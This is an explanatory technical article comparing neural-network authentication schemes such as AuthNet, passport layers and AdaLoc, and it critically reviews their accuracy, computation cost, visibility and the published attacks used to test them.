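# Comparing Model Authentication Schemes on Accuracy, Computation Cost and Visibility

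## How a neural network can be made to work only with a key

A model authentication scheme changes a neural network so that it works properly only when the user supplies a secret key. The network performs about as well as it did before the change when given the key, but its answers are close to guesses otherwise. This is meant to make stolen copies useless, because a trained network is a file, often an expensive one to produce, and anyone who copies it can normally run it. Authorised users may lose some accuracy, handling the key takes some computation, and a thief who notices the mechanism knows what to try to remove. Researchers compare schemes on these three counts.

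### Weights, layers and channels

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a long series of multiplications and additions. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a weight as a value that a model multiplies by another value. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by its own weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In many networks, this function replaces negative sums with zero. For example, with inputs 2, −1 and 3, weights −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4, and a constant of zero, the sum is −2.0, so a neuron using this function outputs 0.

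A layer is a set of neurons, and a deep network stacks layers so that the outputs of one become the inputs of the next. To train the network, a program runs labelled examples through it, computes how far the predictions are from the labels (the loss), and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from weights that already work. Inference is running the trained network on new inputs, and a query is one such run.

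Neural networks for images rely mostly on convolutional layers, which work on channels. A colour photograph has three channels: one grid of numbers each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a kernel, across the image, multiplying and adding at each position. *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that the layer has a separate kernel for every output channel, and that each kernel covers all the input channels and sums over them. Each output channel is therefore a new grid of numbers, known as a feature map, and a layer in the middle of a network may produce hundreds of them. According to the chapter, a channel does not necessarily detect one thing, such as an edge or a patch of fur, because training makes channels useful jointly and one feature may correspond to a mixture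 of several channels. This matters for schemes such as AuthNet that give individual channels a specific role.

Classification accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions, so 40 correct answers out of 50 is 80%. On a test with K equally common classes, random guesses are right 1/K of the time, which is 10% for ten classes and 1% for a hundred. A perfect key-based scheme would reduce the model's accuracy to this level for anyone who stole it without the key.

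### What a thief can do with the file

Companies ship networks to phones, household devices and other equipment so that they can run without a connection and keep the user's data local. This puts the model file on hardware the company does not control. *AUTHNET* (Cai, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,468 apps from American and Chinese app markets in which 41% of the models had no defence. Simple methods, such as searching for telltale file extensions, could extract 66% of the model files. Encryption gives only limited protection, because the device has to decrypt the network to run it, and an attacker can then copy it from memory. The longer first version of the paper (Cai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) adds that encryption may not help at all against a disgruntled insider.

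Owners who keep a network on their own server can control access by checking a password or an account before answering a query, but the network file itself still works for anyone who obtains it. Hardware enclaves, sealed areas of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read, have the same limit. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) use the example of Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models in enclaves on Google's own chips. They argue that such a system secures the place where the model runs but cannot protect a working copy that leaves it, whether through a licence or an installation on a customer's machines. Cryptographic protocols for private inference have a different aim, which is to keep the computation confidential. *SpanKey* (2026) contrasts these protocols, which add much more delay and complexity, with its own scheme, which leaves the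 model unencrypted and only makes its answers useless without a key.

Watermarking is the older response to theft. The owner trains a hidden signature into the network and later uses it to prove where a suspicious copy came from. The signature may sit in the weights, which the owner must then access to check it, or it may consist of odd inputs that the network has learned to label in a prearranged way, which the owner can check by sending queries. In both cases the owner must first find the stolen copy, which runs at full accuracy. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Turn Passive to Active*, a survey of the field, call this passive verification and contrast it with active authorisation control, their term for what authentication schemes do. *Authority Backdoor* (2025), which ties a network to a trigger from one hardware device, also criticises watermarks for being useful only after a breach.

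An authentication scheme assumes that the attacker already has the network file. Cai and colleagues let the attacker read every weight, watch the network run and fine-tune it with some data. Wang and colleagues also let the attacker know the architecture, prune the network and train a copy from its outputs. Both groups make the large assumption that the attacker does not have the key, and leave its protection to others. Cai and colleagues mention enclaves, or separating the step that applies the key from the inference itself, but place the question outside their study. Wang and colleagues treat the hardware that stores and releases keys as trusted. The owner still has to keep a secret, but it is smaller than the whole network, and the large file may leak without disaster.

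Cai and colleagues put the aim into a formula. Let f be the baseline model, meaning the network without authentication, and f′ the protected model. Let x be an input with true label y, and write x⊕k for the same input with the key k applied. Then the scheme should satisfy

|Pr(f′(x⊕k) = y) − Pr(f′(x) = y)| ≥ ε

for some large ε. In words, the chance of a correct answer must differ a great deal between keyed and unkeyed use. Ideally the keyed chance equals that of the baseline model and the unkeyed chance equals that of a guess. The inequality alone asks for less than this. Suppose a baseline model is right 90% of the time and the protected model is right 60% of the time with the key and 10% without it. The gap is a healthy 50 points, and the paying customer has lost a third of the product. Any useful comparison has to bring the baseline model back in.

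The 2024 version has a separate condition, called sensitivity, for keys that are nearly right. If any single value of the key is off by more than some small tolerance, the chance of a correct answer should again fall by at least ε. Without such a condition, an attacker could unlock the network with only a coarse search for the key.

### A key in the input: AuthNet

AuthNet puts the key in the image that the user sends to the network. The network keeps its original layers in the same order, and the weights of its later layers contain the authentication logic, which distinguishes keyed from unkeyed use. The owner adds this logic in three steps, starting from a network that already classifies well.

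The owner first chooses where to divide the network. The layers up to that point are the head, the layers after it are the tail, and the last layer of the head is the gate layer. Dividing the network this way does not move any layers. In VGG13, an image classifier that Cai and colleagues use as their example, the division falls after the ninth of seventeen layers. The head has six convolutional layers and the tail has four. Both also contain pooling layers, which shrink the feature maps, and the tail ends with two ordinary layers. According to Cai and colleagues, the exact point of division matters little as long as the tail has enough layers to learn to recognise the key, and a single convolutional layer is too few.

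The owner uses the least active channels in the gate layer as authentication bits. To find them, the program averages each channel's feature map over all its positions and over many images, then picks the channels with the lowest averages. The reasoning is that a trained network has spare capacity, so a channel that rarely responds contributes little to the classification, and the owner can reuse it as a signal line. In VGG13, the owner takes 10 of the gate layer's 256 channels. Cai and colleagues describe 5% of the channels as enough, and their settings for AlexNet, VGG13 and ResNet18 are near that share. They take a much larger share in smaller networks, with 10 of 40 channels in MobileNet-v3 and 5 of 16 in LeNet.

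The second step finds the key. It has two parts, a mask and an offset, and the user applies them to every image before sending it:

img′ = mask × img + offset

The mask holds one multiplier for each pixel position, and the offset holds one number for each position and colour. The network receives the pixel value multiplied by the mask, plus the offset, so a pixel value of 0.8 with a mask of 0.4 and an offset of 0.1 becomes 0.42. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a key for them consists of 1,024 multipliers and 3,072 offset values.

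Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, but the search for a key keeps the weights of the head fixed and adjusts the mask and offset a little at a time until the keyed images have the desired effect at the gate layer. On the authentication bits, the average activity should rise by a set multiple of the largest average activity anywhere in the layer (2 for VGG13 and 3 for ResNet18). On all other channels, the activity should stay the same so that the information needed for classification still gets through. The loss is the squared distance between this target and the change the key produces. Cai and colleagues use 2,000 images for the search, 200 from each class, and cap the size of the mask and offset values (at 0.5 for most networks) to keep the key from becoming too conspicuous.

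They also define a number for how strongly a key speaks to the gate layer, the discrimination degree:

discrimination degree = ‖change in activity on the authentication bits‖ ÷ ‖activity of the whole layer without the key‖

The double bars stand for the overall size of a list of numbers. Dividing by the normal activity makes the figure comparable across networks with different activation scales.

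At this point the key produces a signal, but nothing responds to it. The third step fine-tunes the tail on a mixture of keyed images with their true labels and plain images with labels drawn at random from all the classes. A plain photograph of a cat may thus be labelled "truck", while its keyed version is labelled "cat". The tail can fit both kinds of data consistently only by making its answer depend on the authentication bits, so it learns to classify images when the bits are active and scatter its answers when they are quiet. The head's weights do not change. For VGG13 this fine-tuning takes 50 passes through the data.

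At inference, the protected network performs the same operations as the baseline model. The averaging over feature maps happens only beforehand, to pick channels and find the key. The only extra computation is the user's preparation of each image, which takes one multiplication and one addition per pixel value.

The design does not prevent an attacker with labelled images from running a similar search for their own key, so a test of the lock has to include forged keys. Cai and colleagues suggest spreading the authentication bits over several layers to make the gate layer harder to attack. The design cannot be applied to text without changes, because its mask and offset operate on pixels.

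Some schemes older than AuthNet also place the key in the input. *AdvParams* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes one that shuffles the pixels of all training images according to a secret rule and trains a network on the shuffled images, so that the network does not work on ordinary ones. This scheme requires training from scratch, whereas a model owner using AuthNet can start with a trained network and retrain only the later part.

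### A key inside a layer: passports

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) introduced passport layers in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* to defend watermarked networks against what they call an ambiguity attack. In this attack, a thief takes a watermarked network and, without changing its weights, searches for a second watermark that the network also appears to carry. The thief and the owner can then both appear to prove ownership. Fan and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that the network's accuracy on its ordinary task doesn't depend on the watermark, so the thief can claim a fake one without losing accuracy. Passport layers make the accuracy depend on a secret, which also stops the network from working properly for anyone who doesn't have it.

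The mechanism uses a step that most convolutional networks contain anyway. After a convolution, the network multiplies each channel by one number, the scale, and adds another, the shift:

output = scale × (W * X) + shift

Here X is the input to the layer, W is the layer's kernel, and the star stands for convolution. In an ordinary network, training finds the scale and shift and the file stores them. A passport layer stores neither. It computes them from the kernel and a pair of secret arrays, the passport:

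scale = Avg(W * P₁)  shift = Avg(W * P₂)

Each array P has the form of an input to that layer. The network convolves P with the kernel as it would a real input, then averages the result over all positions to get one number per channel.

A wrong passport distorts a layer's output. Suppose a layer has one channel and its kernel is the single weight 0.5. If the values of the genuine P₁ average 2, the scale is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the signal passes unchanged. If a forger supplies an array whose values average −0.4, the scale is 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.2, so the output has the wrong sign and is a fifth of its proper size. In a real network, each of the many channels gets its own wrong scale and shift, and the errors carry over from one protected layer to the next.

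During training, the passport stays fixed while the kernels adapt to it, until the computed scales and shifts suit the task. Fan and colleagues add a loss term that also controls the sign of each scale. The owner chooses a string of plus and minus signs, and the term penalises any scale that has the wrong sign or a size below a small threshold (0.1 by default). The signs then encode a signature, such as the owner's name in binary. The signature is used to prove ownership, and the lock works without it.

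A passport may consist of random numbers between −1 and 1, but the authors prefer to feed a set of images through a trained network of the same architecture, collect the feature maps at every layer, and pick one image's maps at random for each layer. With 20 images and the five passport layers of their AlexNet, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible passports. This number applies to someone who has the same 20 images and the same trained network. An outsider without them faces a different and presumably much harder search.

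Fan and colleagues describe three versions of the passport method, of which only V1 is an authentication scheme in the sense used here. In V1 the owner gives legitimate users the passport along with the network, which needs it at every inference, and the users must keep it safe. In V2 the owner trains the network to run either with ordinary stored scales and shifts or with passport layers, then distributes it without the passport layers, so anyone can use it. The owner uses the passport only in a dispute, adding the layers back to show that the network still performs. V3 adds a set of trigger images to V2 so that the owner can make a first claim through remote queries. A figure for "the passport method" can therefore describe a locked network or an unlocked one. The comparison with AuthNet uses V1.

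Neither formula contains X, the user's input, so the scale and shift are the same for every image as long as the passport and the kernel stay the same. V1 as Fan and colleagues wrote it recomputes them at each forward pass, but an implementation could compute them once and store them.

*CHIP* (2025), a successor to this design, gives each registered user a separate passport bound to that user's copy of the model. The user must present this passport to use the model normally. *SpanKey*, another successor, also acts in the middle of the network, injecting the key into its internal values.

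### A key made of weights: AdaLoc

The third place for a key is among the weights themselves. In AdaLoc, the scheme of Wang and colleagues, the owner takes a small set of influential weights out of the network and gives them to authorised users separately. The key is a list of pairs, each with a position in the network and the value that belongs there:

key = {(i, vᵢ) : i in S}

S is the set of chosen positions. Locking sets the weights at these positions to zero, and unlocking restores their original values. Suppose a network had five weights, 0.9, −0.05, 0.02, −1.3 and 0.1, and the owner zeroed the two largest in absolute value. The locked file would contain 0, −0.05, 0.02, 0 and 0.1, and the key would be the position and original value of each zeroed weight, (1, 0.9) and (4, −1.3).

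By default, the key takes 5% of the network, chosen by the size of the weights. The paper describes this choice in two ways that do not quite match. In its step-by-step procedure, the program adds up the absolute weights of each filter or neuron in a layer, ranks the totals and removes the top 5% of filters or neurons whole, along with the parts of the next layer that depend on them. In its mathematical analysis, the program picks the single weights with the largest absolute values. An evaluator would want to know which method an implementation uses, since a filter made entirely of zeros looks different in a file from zeros scattered through a layer. With either method, the key is large compared with AuthNet's. At 5%, a network with ten million weights has a key of half a million pairs.

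Using size to estimate a weight's influence takes little computation and no training data. Large weights affect later layers more, so removing them should do the most harm. Wang and colleagues support this with a bound on how much the network's outputs can vary. If the key consists of the largest weights in each layer, making up a fraction α of that layer's weights, removing them multiplies the leading term of the bound by at most (1 − α) per layer, or (1 − α)ᴸ over L layers. With α = 0.05, at most 60% of that term remains after ten layers and at most 8% after fifty. As the outputs vary less, the network gets closer to giving the same answer for every input.

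The bound gives only limited support. It assumes a fully connected network whose weights behave like independent random draws, which trained weights do not. More importantly, a classifier picks the class with the highest score, so shrinking all the scores in proportion would not change its prediction. The collapse in accuracy has to come from losing specific information in the removed weights, and only an experiment can show that this happens.

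The reason for building a scheme in this way is that owners update their networks. Fine-tuning changes weights all over the network and can wash out a lock that depends on their exact values, after which the owner has to install a new lock and send everyone a new file. With AdaLoc the owner fine-tunes only the weights in S and freezes the rest:

minimise the loss on the new data, subject to θⱼ = θⱼ* for every j outside S

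where θ* stands for the original weights. All that the network learns from the update ends up inside the key. The locked file that users already have stays valid, and the owner sends out a new list of values. Wang and colleagues rely on large weights a second time here, arguing that they are also the ones that fine-tuning moves most, so that an update confined to them can come close to a full one.

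Before any such update, an unlocked AdaLoc network has the same weights as the baseline model, so it needs no special input and performs no extra operations per query. It is also unprotected while unlocked, and anyone who copies it from memory gets a fully working model. An AuthNet model is never exposed in this way, because its tail keeps the altered weights and still requires a keyed image.

AdvParams, published by Xue, Wu and their co-authors in 2021, is an earlier scheme in the same family. The owner runs a small set of labelled images through the network and, for one layer at a time, computes which single weight would raise the loss most if it changed. The owner then shifts that weight in the direction that raises the loss, by an amount proportional to the spread of weights in the layer, and repeats the process until the loss passes a threshold. The key consists of the positions of the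 altered weights and the amounts added, which an authorised user subtracts to restore the network. Xue and colleagues clip each altered weight to keep it within the normal range for its layer, where an observer would be less likely to notice it than a zero. The method needs no retraining but, unlike AdaLoc, it needs some labelled data. Other schemes in this family swap the positions of weights without changing their values, and the key is the rule for putting them back.

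### The three measures

The survey by Xue and colleagues lists many criteria for evaluating an active protection scheme, including overhead, the performance that authorised users get, and how well the user's identifying mark is hidden. Cai and colleagues compare AuthNet with passports on three criteria: accuracy for legitimate users, computation cost, and imperceptibility.

Accuracy comes first. Legitimate accuracy, ACC_leg in the AuthNet paper, is the accuracy of the protected model with the correct key. The price that authorised users pay is the accuracy drop:

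accuracy drop = ACC_baseline − ACC_leg

The drop in accuracy is the baseline model's accuracy minus the protected model's accuracy with the key, in percentage points. If the baseline scores 90% and the protected model scores 88%, the drop is 2 points. That is 2.2% of the original accuracy, or a 20% increase in errors, from 10 in a hundred to 12. Both models must be trained with the same data and effort, or the difference will reflect the training as well as the lock.

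Unauthorised accuracy, called ACC_ill in the same paper, is the network's accuracy without the correct key. Cai and colleagues measure it on unmodified images. The three measures are meaningful only if a scheme keeps this accuracy low, because a scheme that did nothing to the network would have no accuracy drop, no extra computation and perfect invisibility.

Computation cost is the extra time, operations, memory or energy that the scheme requires, relative to the baseline model:

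relative cost = (cost of protected model − cost of baseline model) ÷ cost of baseline model

If a query takes 2.0 milliseconds on the baseline model and 2.1 on the protected one, the relative overhead is 5%. The formula applies separately to training, to loading the model and to each query, because the designs add computation at different stages. With AuthNet, the owner runs the key search and the fine-tuning, and the user prepares each image. With AdaLoc, the user does the extra work once, when putting the values back into the network. V1 of the passport method adds work to training and, in its original form, to every query. The measure Cai and colleagues call CC covers only inference time, averaged over ten repetitions, so it leaves out the owner's computation.

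Imperceptibility is how hard it is for an inspector to tell that the mechanism exists, where it is, or what the key is. An inspector is anyone who examines a model to find authentication logic. They may have white-box access (seeing the weights and internal values) or black-box access (sending inputs and reading the answers). An attacker wants useful answers without the key, and may or may not need to inspect the model first.

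The 2024 version of *AUTHNET* defines transparency as the aim that attackers should not perceive the mechanism, even with white-box access. The reasons it gives for expecting this are that the network's structure does not change and that activity at the gate layer changes only inconspicuously. It adds that observing a few keyed inputs should not reveal the key. It gives no figures for any of these claims. The survey's criterion is narrower and covers only whether a person can see the mark in a keyed image.

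Visibility can still be measured numerically with a detection test, in which an inspector receives equal numbers of protected and baseline models and has to say which are which. An inspector who cannot tell them apart will be right about 50% of the time, so accuracy reliably above that is evidence of visibility. Each thing the inspector might learn needs its own version of the test, because an inspector can learn one without learning another. For example, an inspector who finds a passport layer in a file knows that there is a lock and where it is, but still does not have the passport.

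## Fixing the test conditions and checking that the lock works

A scheme that does nothing would score perfectly on all three measures, so an evaluator first has to check that the lock stops people without the key. The first test is to run the protected model as a thief would, with no key or a wrong one. The second is to measure how much accuracy an attacker can recover with some labelled data and computing time. Most published schemes do well on the first test. The second is harder to carry out, and several published results come from attacks too weak to show much about the scheme.

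### Accuracy without the key

The natural floor for unauthorised accuracy is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 1/K for K equally common classes. A network that gives every input the same answer also scores 1/K, and Wang and colleagues designed AdaLoc to push a locked network towards doing this. When they removed the key from a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 1.2%. On a four-class set of news articles, it fell from 87.2% to 25.3%. If some classes are more common than others, the floor is higher, because always naming the most common class beats random guessing. If that class makes up 30% of the test set, a network that always names it scores 30%.

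AuthNet stays some way above the floor. Cai and colleagues ran plain images through six protected networks and got between 13.98% and 34.84% right. The networks differ in their number of classes and in how good they were to begin with, so the raw figures are hard to compare. One way to put them on a common scale is to work out how much of the baseline model's advantage over guessing remains:

remaining advantage = (ACC_ill − 1/K) ÷ (ACC_baseline − 1/K)

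| Network | Classes | Baseline accuracy | Unauthorised accuracy | Remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 10 | 98.66% | 15.62% | 6% |
| ResNet50 | 20 | 76.74% | 13.98% | 13% |
| ResNet18 | 10 | 92.00% | 21.70% | 14% |
| VGG13 | 10 | 87.87% | 23.03% | 17% |
| MobileNet-v3 | 10 | 86.69% | 26.02% | 21% |
| AlexNet | 10 | 88.02% | 34.84% | 32% |

ResNet50 has the lowest unauthorised accuracy, but it is not the closest to chance. According to the 2024 version of the paper, Cai and colleagues used only the 20 coarse labels of CIFAR-100, so chance is 5% and ResNet50 scores nearly three times that. The six unauthorised accuracies average 22.5%, slightly more than the 22.03% that the paper states.

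Cai and colleagues argue that a network does not have to reach the floor to be secure, as long as it is too inaccurate to use. That is reasonable if the thief runs the file unmodified. But if accuracy is above the floor, the network's answers to plain images still carry some information about the true class, and further training might amplify it.

Without the key, a score below the floor can be worse than one above it, because the wrong answers may follow a pattern that an attacker can reverse. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *IDEA*, rebuilt four earlier schemes on ResNet-18 and compared them with their own, which hides the key in each image as an invisible pattern. One earlier scheme, SSAT, scored only 0.60% on CIFAR-10 without the key, where random guessing would score about 10%. As Xu and colleagues point out, SSAT trains the network to answer every plain image with the next label along,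 so anyone who notices the shift can undo it. Yet one of their own protected networks, an SENet, scored 1.79% on the same images, also far too low for guessing. An evaluator should look at the full table of true classes against answers, because a single accuracy figure can hide this kind of pattern.

In their comparison, Cai and colleagues give no unauthorised accuracy for passports, on the grounds that the network gives no answer without one. But an attacker can supply arrays of the right shape as fake passports. Fan and colleagues tested this with 50 fake passports, repeating each experiment five times. Random passports gave about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. On this test, passports do better than AuthNet by about 12 points on ResNet18 and 25 on AlexNet, an advantage missing from Cai and colleagues' comparison.

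The result also depends on the data. When Xu and colleagues rebuilt the passport method, it scored 7.82% without the key on CIFAR-10 but 38.96% on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs that also has ten classes.

### Keys that are nearly right

A random key is the easiest wrong key to reject, but a dishonest customer may hold the key to a different copy, and an attacker may have learned part of the right one. Xu and colleagues tried each of ten keys on each of ten protected copies, and accuracy was always below 20% when the key belonged to another copy. They then flipped single bits of the correct key. On the datasets with small images, one wrong bit severely reduced accuracy, and three brought it to 21% or less. On ImageNet-10, one wrong bit lowered accuracy by only about 4%, and it took 13 to lower it by more than 40%.

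A gradual loss of accuracy matters because it lets an attacker see partial success. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) concerns a scheme in which a secret derived from a chip's physical quirks decides which columns of weights to swap. Accuracy improved slightly with each correct guess about the key, so the time needed grew in proportion to the key's length instead of exponentially. Across 100 locked networks, the attack recovered 85% of the key within minutes and raised accuracy to 93%, compared with 96% for the original. Xu and colleagues rely on the number of possible keys, citing a key of 1,024 bits, but that number doesn't account for this kind of attack. However, they tested keys with at most 24 wrong bits, while a random key would have around 512, so it is unclear whether an attacker with no knowledge of the key would see accuracy improve with each correct guess.

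Cai and colleagues support AuthNet's sensitivity condition by calculating how much the pixel values of 100 keyed images of handwritten digits can change while the network's answer provably stays the same. The limit was 0.00492 for AuthNet and 0.02554 for an ordinary LeNet. The paper describes this as nearly a tenfold difference, but it is about fivefold. The proof covers only changes up to the limit, and the network may still answer correctly well beyond it, so a small limit does not show that nearly correct keys fail.

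More direct evidence comes from an experiment in the 2024 version, where the attacker intercepts some images both with and without the key and estimates the key from the difference. With 100 such pairs, accuracy reached 42.29% on VGG13 and 48.28% on AlexNet, which is 19 and 13 percentage points higher than with plain images. Accuracy was similar with 500 pairs. Adding random noise to the keyed images reduced accuracy with 100 pairs to 28.90% and 42.85%. These results show that even a crude estimate of the key helps the attacker, though only modestly.

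### What the stolen file adds to the attacker's own data

The most useful single figure is the best accuracy an attacker reaches with a stated share of labelled data. It needs something to stand beside, because anyone who has labelled images can train a network on them without stealing anything. Let A(s) be the attacker's best accuracy with a share s of the training data, and F(s) the accuracy of a fresh network with the same architecture, trained on the same images. Then:

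attacker's gain = A(s) − F(s)

If the gain is close to zero, the stolen file gives the attacker almost no advantage. A correctly measured gain cannot be negative, because the attacker can always discard the stolen weights and start from scratch.

*SpanKey* compares fine-tuning a locked network with training a new one from scratch on the same data. The locked network had been trained to refuse inputs without the key. With 50 labelled examples from a ten-class task, fine-tuning restored accuracy to 97.9%, while training from scratch reached 64.8%. With 5,000 examples, the figures were 99.1% and 96.9%. The advantage of fine-tuning shrank from 33 points to 2, although the lock was equally broken in both cases. An evaluator should therefore test several amounts of data, including very small ones.

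For CIFAR-10, figures for fresh training are available from research on coreset selection, which means picking a small part of a dataset to train on. These studies usually include a random subset for comparison. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) reports accuracies of 57.2% for a random 5% of the images, 67.8% for 10%, 79.6% for 20% and 88.2% for 50%. A tenth of the labels in these experiments were deliberately wrong, so training on clean labels should give higher accuracy. With all 50,000 images, the noisy labels gave 90.8%, while a fresh ResNet-18 trained on clean labels reached 95.42% in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (2026). The noisy-label figures are good enough for a rough check, but a proper evaluation would need its own freshly trained networks.

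Cai and colleagues tested attackers who keep AuthNet's weights fixed and search for a key of their own. The attacker reached 70.93% accuracy on VGG13 with 10% of the training data and 71.13% on ResNet18 with 5%. These results beat the fresh networks by about 3 points on VGG13 and 14 on ResNet18, though clean labels would probably eliminate the 3-point gain. Cai and colleagues stress that the attacker needs at least half of the training data to get within 10 points of the original accuracy, and call this requirement prohibitive. With that much data, the attack is pointless because a fresh network does better.

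An owner should worry about how little data the attacker needed on ResNet50. With 2% of the training data, or 1,000 images, the attacker reached 66.54% accuracy, about 10 points below the baseline model. A fresh network would probably not come close, since training on 2,500 images of the easier CIFAR-10 yielded only 57.2%. Using half of the training set raised the attacker's accuracy only to 70.31%.

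Passports have a longer history of attacks. Fan and colleagues gave their attacker the whole training set, froze the network's weights and searched for scale and shift values that would work. The best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84% for AlexNet and 70% for ResNet-18, and they concluded that an adversary could not maintain the network's original performance. *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) contradicted this conclusion. Its attack replaced each passport layer with an ordinary layer attached to a small trainable block, which made it easier for training to change the signs of the scales. With 10% of CIFAR-10, it reached 88.20% on an AlexNet with five passport layers, against 88.88% with the genuine passport, and 92.11% on a ResNet-18 with 18 passport layers, against 94.81%. The attack gained 20 points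 or more over fresh training.

The attack worked with little data, and with data the owner had not used for training. With 1,000 images, Chen and colleagues got 84.22% on AlexNet, about what Fan and colleagues got with 50,000. With 2,000 images that were not in the owner's training data, they got 85.67% on a ResNet18 whose proper accuracy was 93.12%. Results were weaker on Caltech-256, a harder set with 256 classes, at 47.85% against 55.43%. Only the attack changed between 2019 and 2023, not the passport method. Any published accuracy for an attacker is a lower bound on what a better attacker would achieve.

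### Attacks that do worse than starting afresh

Some lower bounds are too low to be useful. *LymphNode* (2026) proposes a lock that the owner adds to a finished network as a plug-in. In its test, the attacker fine-tunes on 10% of CIFAR-10 for 50 passes and reaches 52.46% accuracy against LymphNode and 54.89% against passports. The paper concludes that the two resist fine-tuning about equally well. Wang and colleagues gave an attacker up to 20% of the data and report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 never exceeded 26.6% with AdaLoc. Cai and colleagues compared AuthNet with passports by freezing each network, adding one layer after it, and training only that layer on 20% of CIFAR-10. The table compares these results and the earlier ones with fresh training on the same share of the data, using the noisy-label figures.

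| Scheme | Attack | Share of CIFAR-10 | Attacker's accuracy | Fresh training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passports, ResNet18 | substitute layers | 10% | 92.11% | 67.8% |
| Passports, AlexNet | substitute layers | 10% | 88.20% | 67.8% |
| AuthNet, ResNet18 | search for a key | 5% | 71.13% | 57.2% |
| AuthNet, VGG13 | search for a key | 10% | 70.93% | 67.8% |
| Passports | fine-tuning | 10% | 54.89% | 67.8% |
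| LymphNode | fine-tuning | 10% | 52.46% | 67.8% |
| Passports, ResNet18 | extra layer | 20% | 59.48% | 79.6% |
| AdaLoc | fine-tuning | up to 20% | 26.6% | 79.6% |
| AuthNet, ResNet18 | extra layer | 20% | 15.95% | 79.6% |

In the last five rows, the attacker would have done better without the stolen file. The figures depend at least as much on how the researchers set up the attack as on how strong the lock is. For passports, the attacker's accuracy with 10% of the data ranges from 54.89% to 92.11%, depending on who ran the attack and how.

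The extra-layer comparison shows the problem most clearly. Cai and colleagues take the attacker's accuracy of 59.48% on passports and 15.95% on AuthNet as a sign that AuthNet is more secure (their running text gives 56% and 11.3% for the same experiment). But AuthNet on ResNet18 already scores 21.70% on plain images without an attack. An added layer that passed its input through unchanged would keep that score, so training the layer lowered the attacker's accuracy. On AlexNet, accuracy fell from 34.84% before the attack to 12.01% after it. Training evidently went wrong, so the AuthNet figure is almost no evidence of security. The passport figure is still useful because it proves that at least that much accuracy was recoverable.

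Cai and colleagues got the same result when they spread the authentication bits over three layers of VGG13. The model's accuracy on plain images was 39.09%, and an attack with 10% of the data lowered this to 29.4%. With half of the data, the attacker reached 72.06%, well below the accuracy from fresh training.

AdaLoc's 26.6% probably has a similar explanation. The locked file keeps 95% of the network, and the attacker can train all of it, so a well-tuned attack is unlikely to score 50 points lower than training from a random start. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the key. For attacks by distillation, pruning or added components, they rely on the analysis of an earlier scheme.

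### Tests that measure something else

AuthNet's fine-tuning table leaves out the most obvious attack, in which someone who wants a CIFAR-10 classifier and has some labelled CIFAR-10 images fine-tunes the whole network on them. Cai and colleagues instead fine-tuned two protected networks on other datasets and then measured them on CIFAR-10 again. After training on STL10, a photograph dataset with nearly the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, unauthorised accuracy rose from 23.03% to 42.57% on VGG13 and from 21.70% to 48.74% on ResNet18. Training on traffic signs left it at about 22% on both. They call the attack a failure. *SpanKey*'s result with 50 labels shows how much the missing test can matter.

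The STL10 experiment may even have been a success for the attacker. After fine-tuning, ResNet18 scored 79.85% on STL10, which Cai and colleagues mention to show that the fine-tuning was effective. That accuracy might satisfy a thief who wants to classify similar photographs. Judging how much the stolen weights contributed would require a comparison with a network trained from scratch on STL10's 5,000 labelled images.

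AuthNet's test of model extraction is limited in a different way, because it mostly confirms the unauthorised accuracy already measured. In this test, an attacker trains a substitute network to copy the protected network's outputs. Substitutes for an ordinary VGG13 reached 85.57% and 83.0% accuracy with two methods, while those for AuthNet's VGG13 reached 26.48% and 26.7%. However, the protected network classifies only 23.03% of plain images correctly, so a faithful copy of its outputs could hardly score much higher.

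Wang and colleagues locked a ResNet-152 trained on handwritten digits, then retrained it for CIFAR-100 and measured its accuracy without the key. Accuracy was 1.02% with AdaLoc and 87.01% with AdvParams. Two other schemes that hold back weights, NNSplitter and CoreLocker, scored 86.20% and 76.26%. Before the update, all four schemes had been at or near 10% on the digits, which is chance level. Retraining the whole network undid the three older locks. AdaLoc updates only the key, so the file without the key contains nothing learned from CIFAR-100, and a score near 1%, chance level for 100 classes, is expected.

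This is good evidence that an owner can update an AdaLoc network without locking it again. It does not show that attackers can break the older schemes so easily, because an owner using an older scheme could lock the updated network before sending it out.

### What to hold fixed

Most of these problems come from conditions that differed between the things compared, or that nobody reported. An evaluator should settle the following before running anything:

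- The network and the scheme's settings. All schemes should protect the same architecture, and the report should state how strongly each is set, since AuthNet, for one, can trade legitimate accuracy for a tighter lock. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), which ties networks to particular devices, found that about five passes of retraining restored most of the accuracy at one sparsity setting, 0.50, but that retraining did not restore the original accuracy at 0.05 or 0.25.
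- The data. This covers the training images, the test images and the set of classes, as well as whether the attacker's images come from the owner's training set. Chen and colleagues tested both cases.
- Training effort. Cai and colleagues ran every search for a key for ten passes through the attacker's data, so an attacker with 5% of the images made a tenth as many updates as one with 50%. The results mix the effect of data with that of effort. *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* avoids this by giving smaller subsets more passes, so that the total amount of training matches.
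- The tuning budget. Each attack should get the same number of attempts to find good settings, and so should the fresh network.
- Software and hardware. These matter most for timing, but library versions can also affect training. *SubZeroCore* (2025), another coreset study, names its graphics card and the versions of its main libraries.
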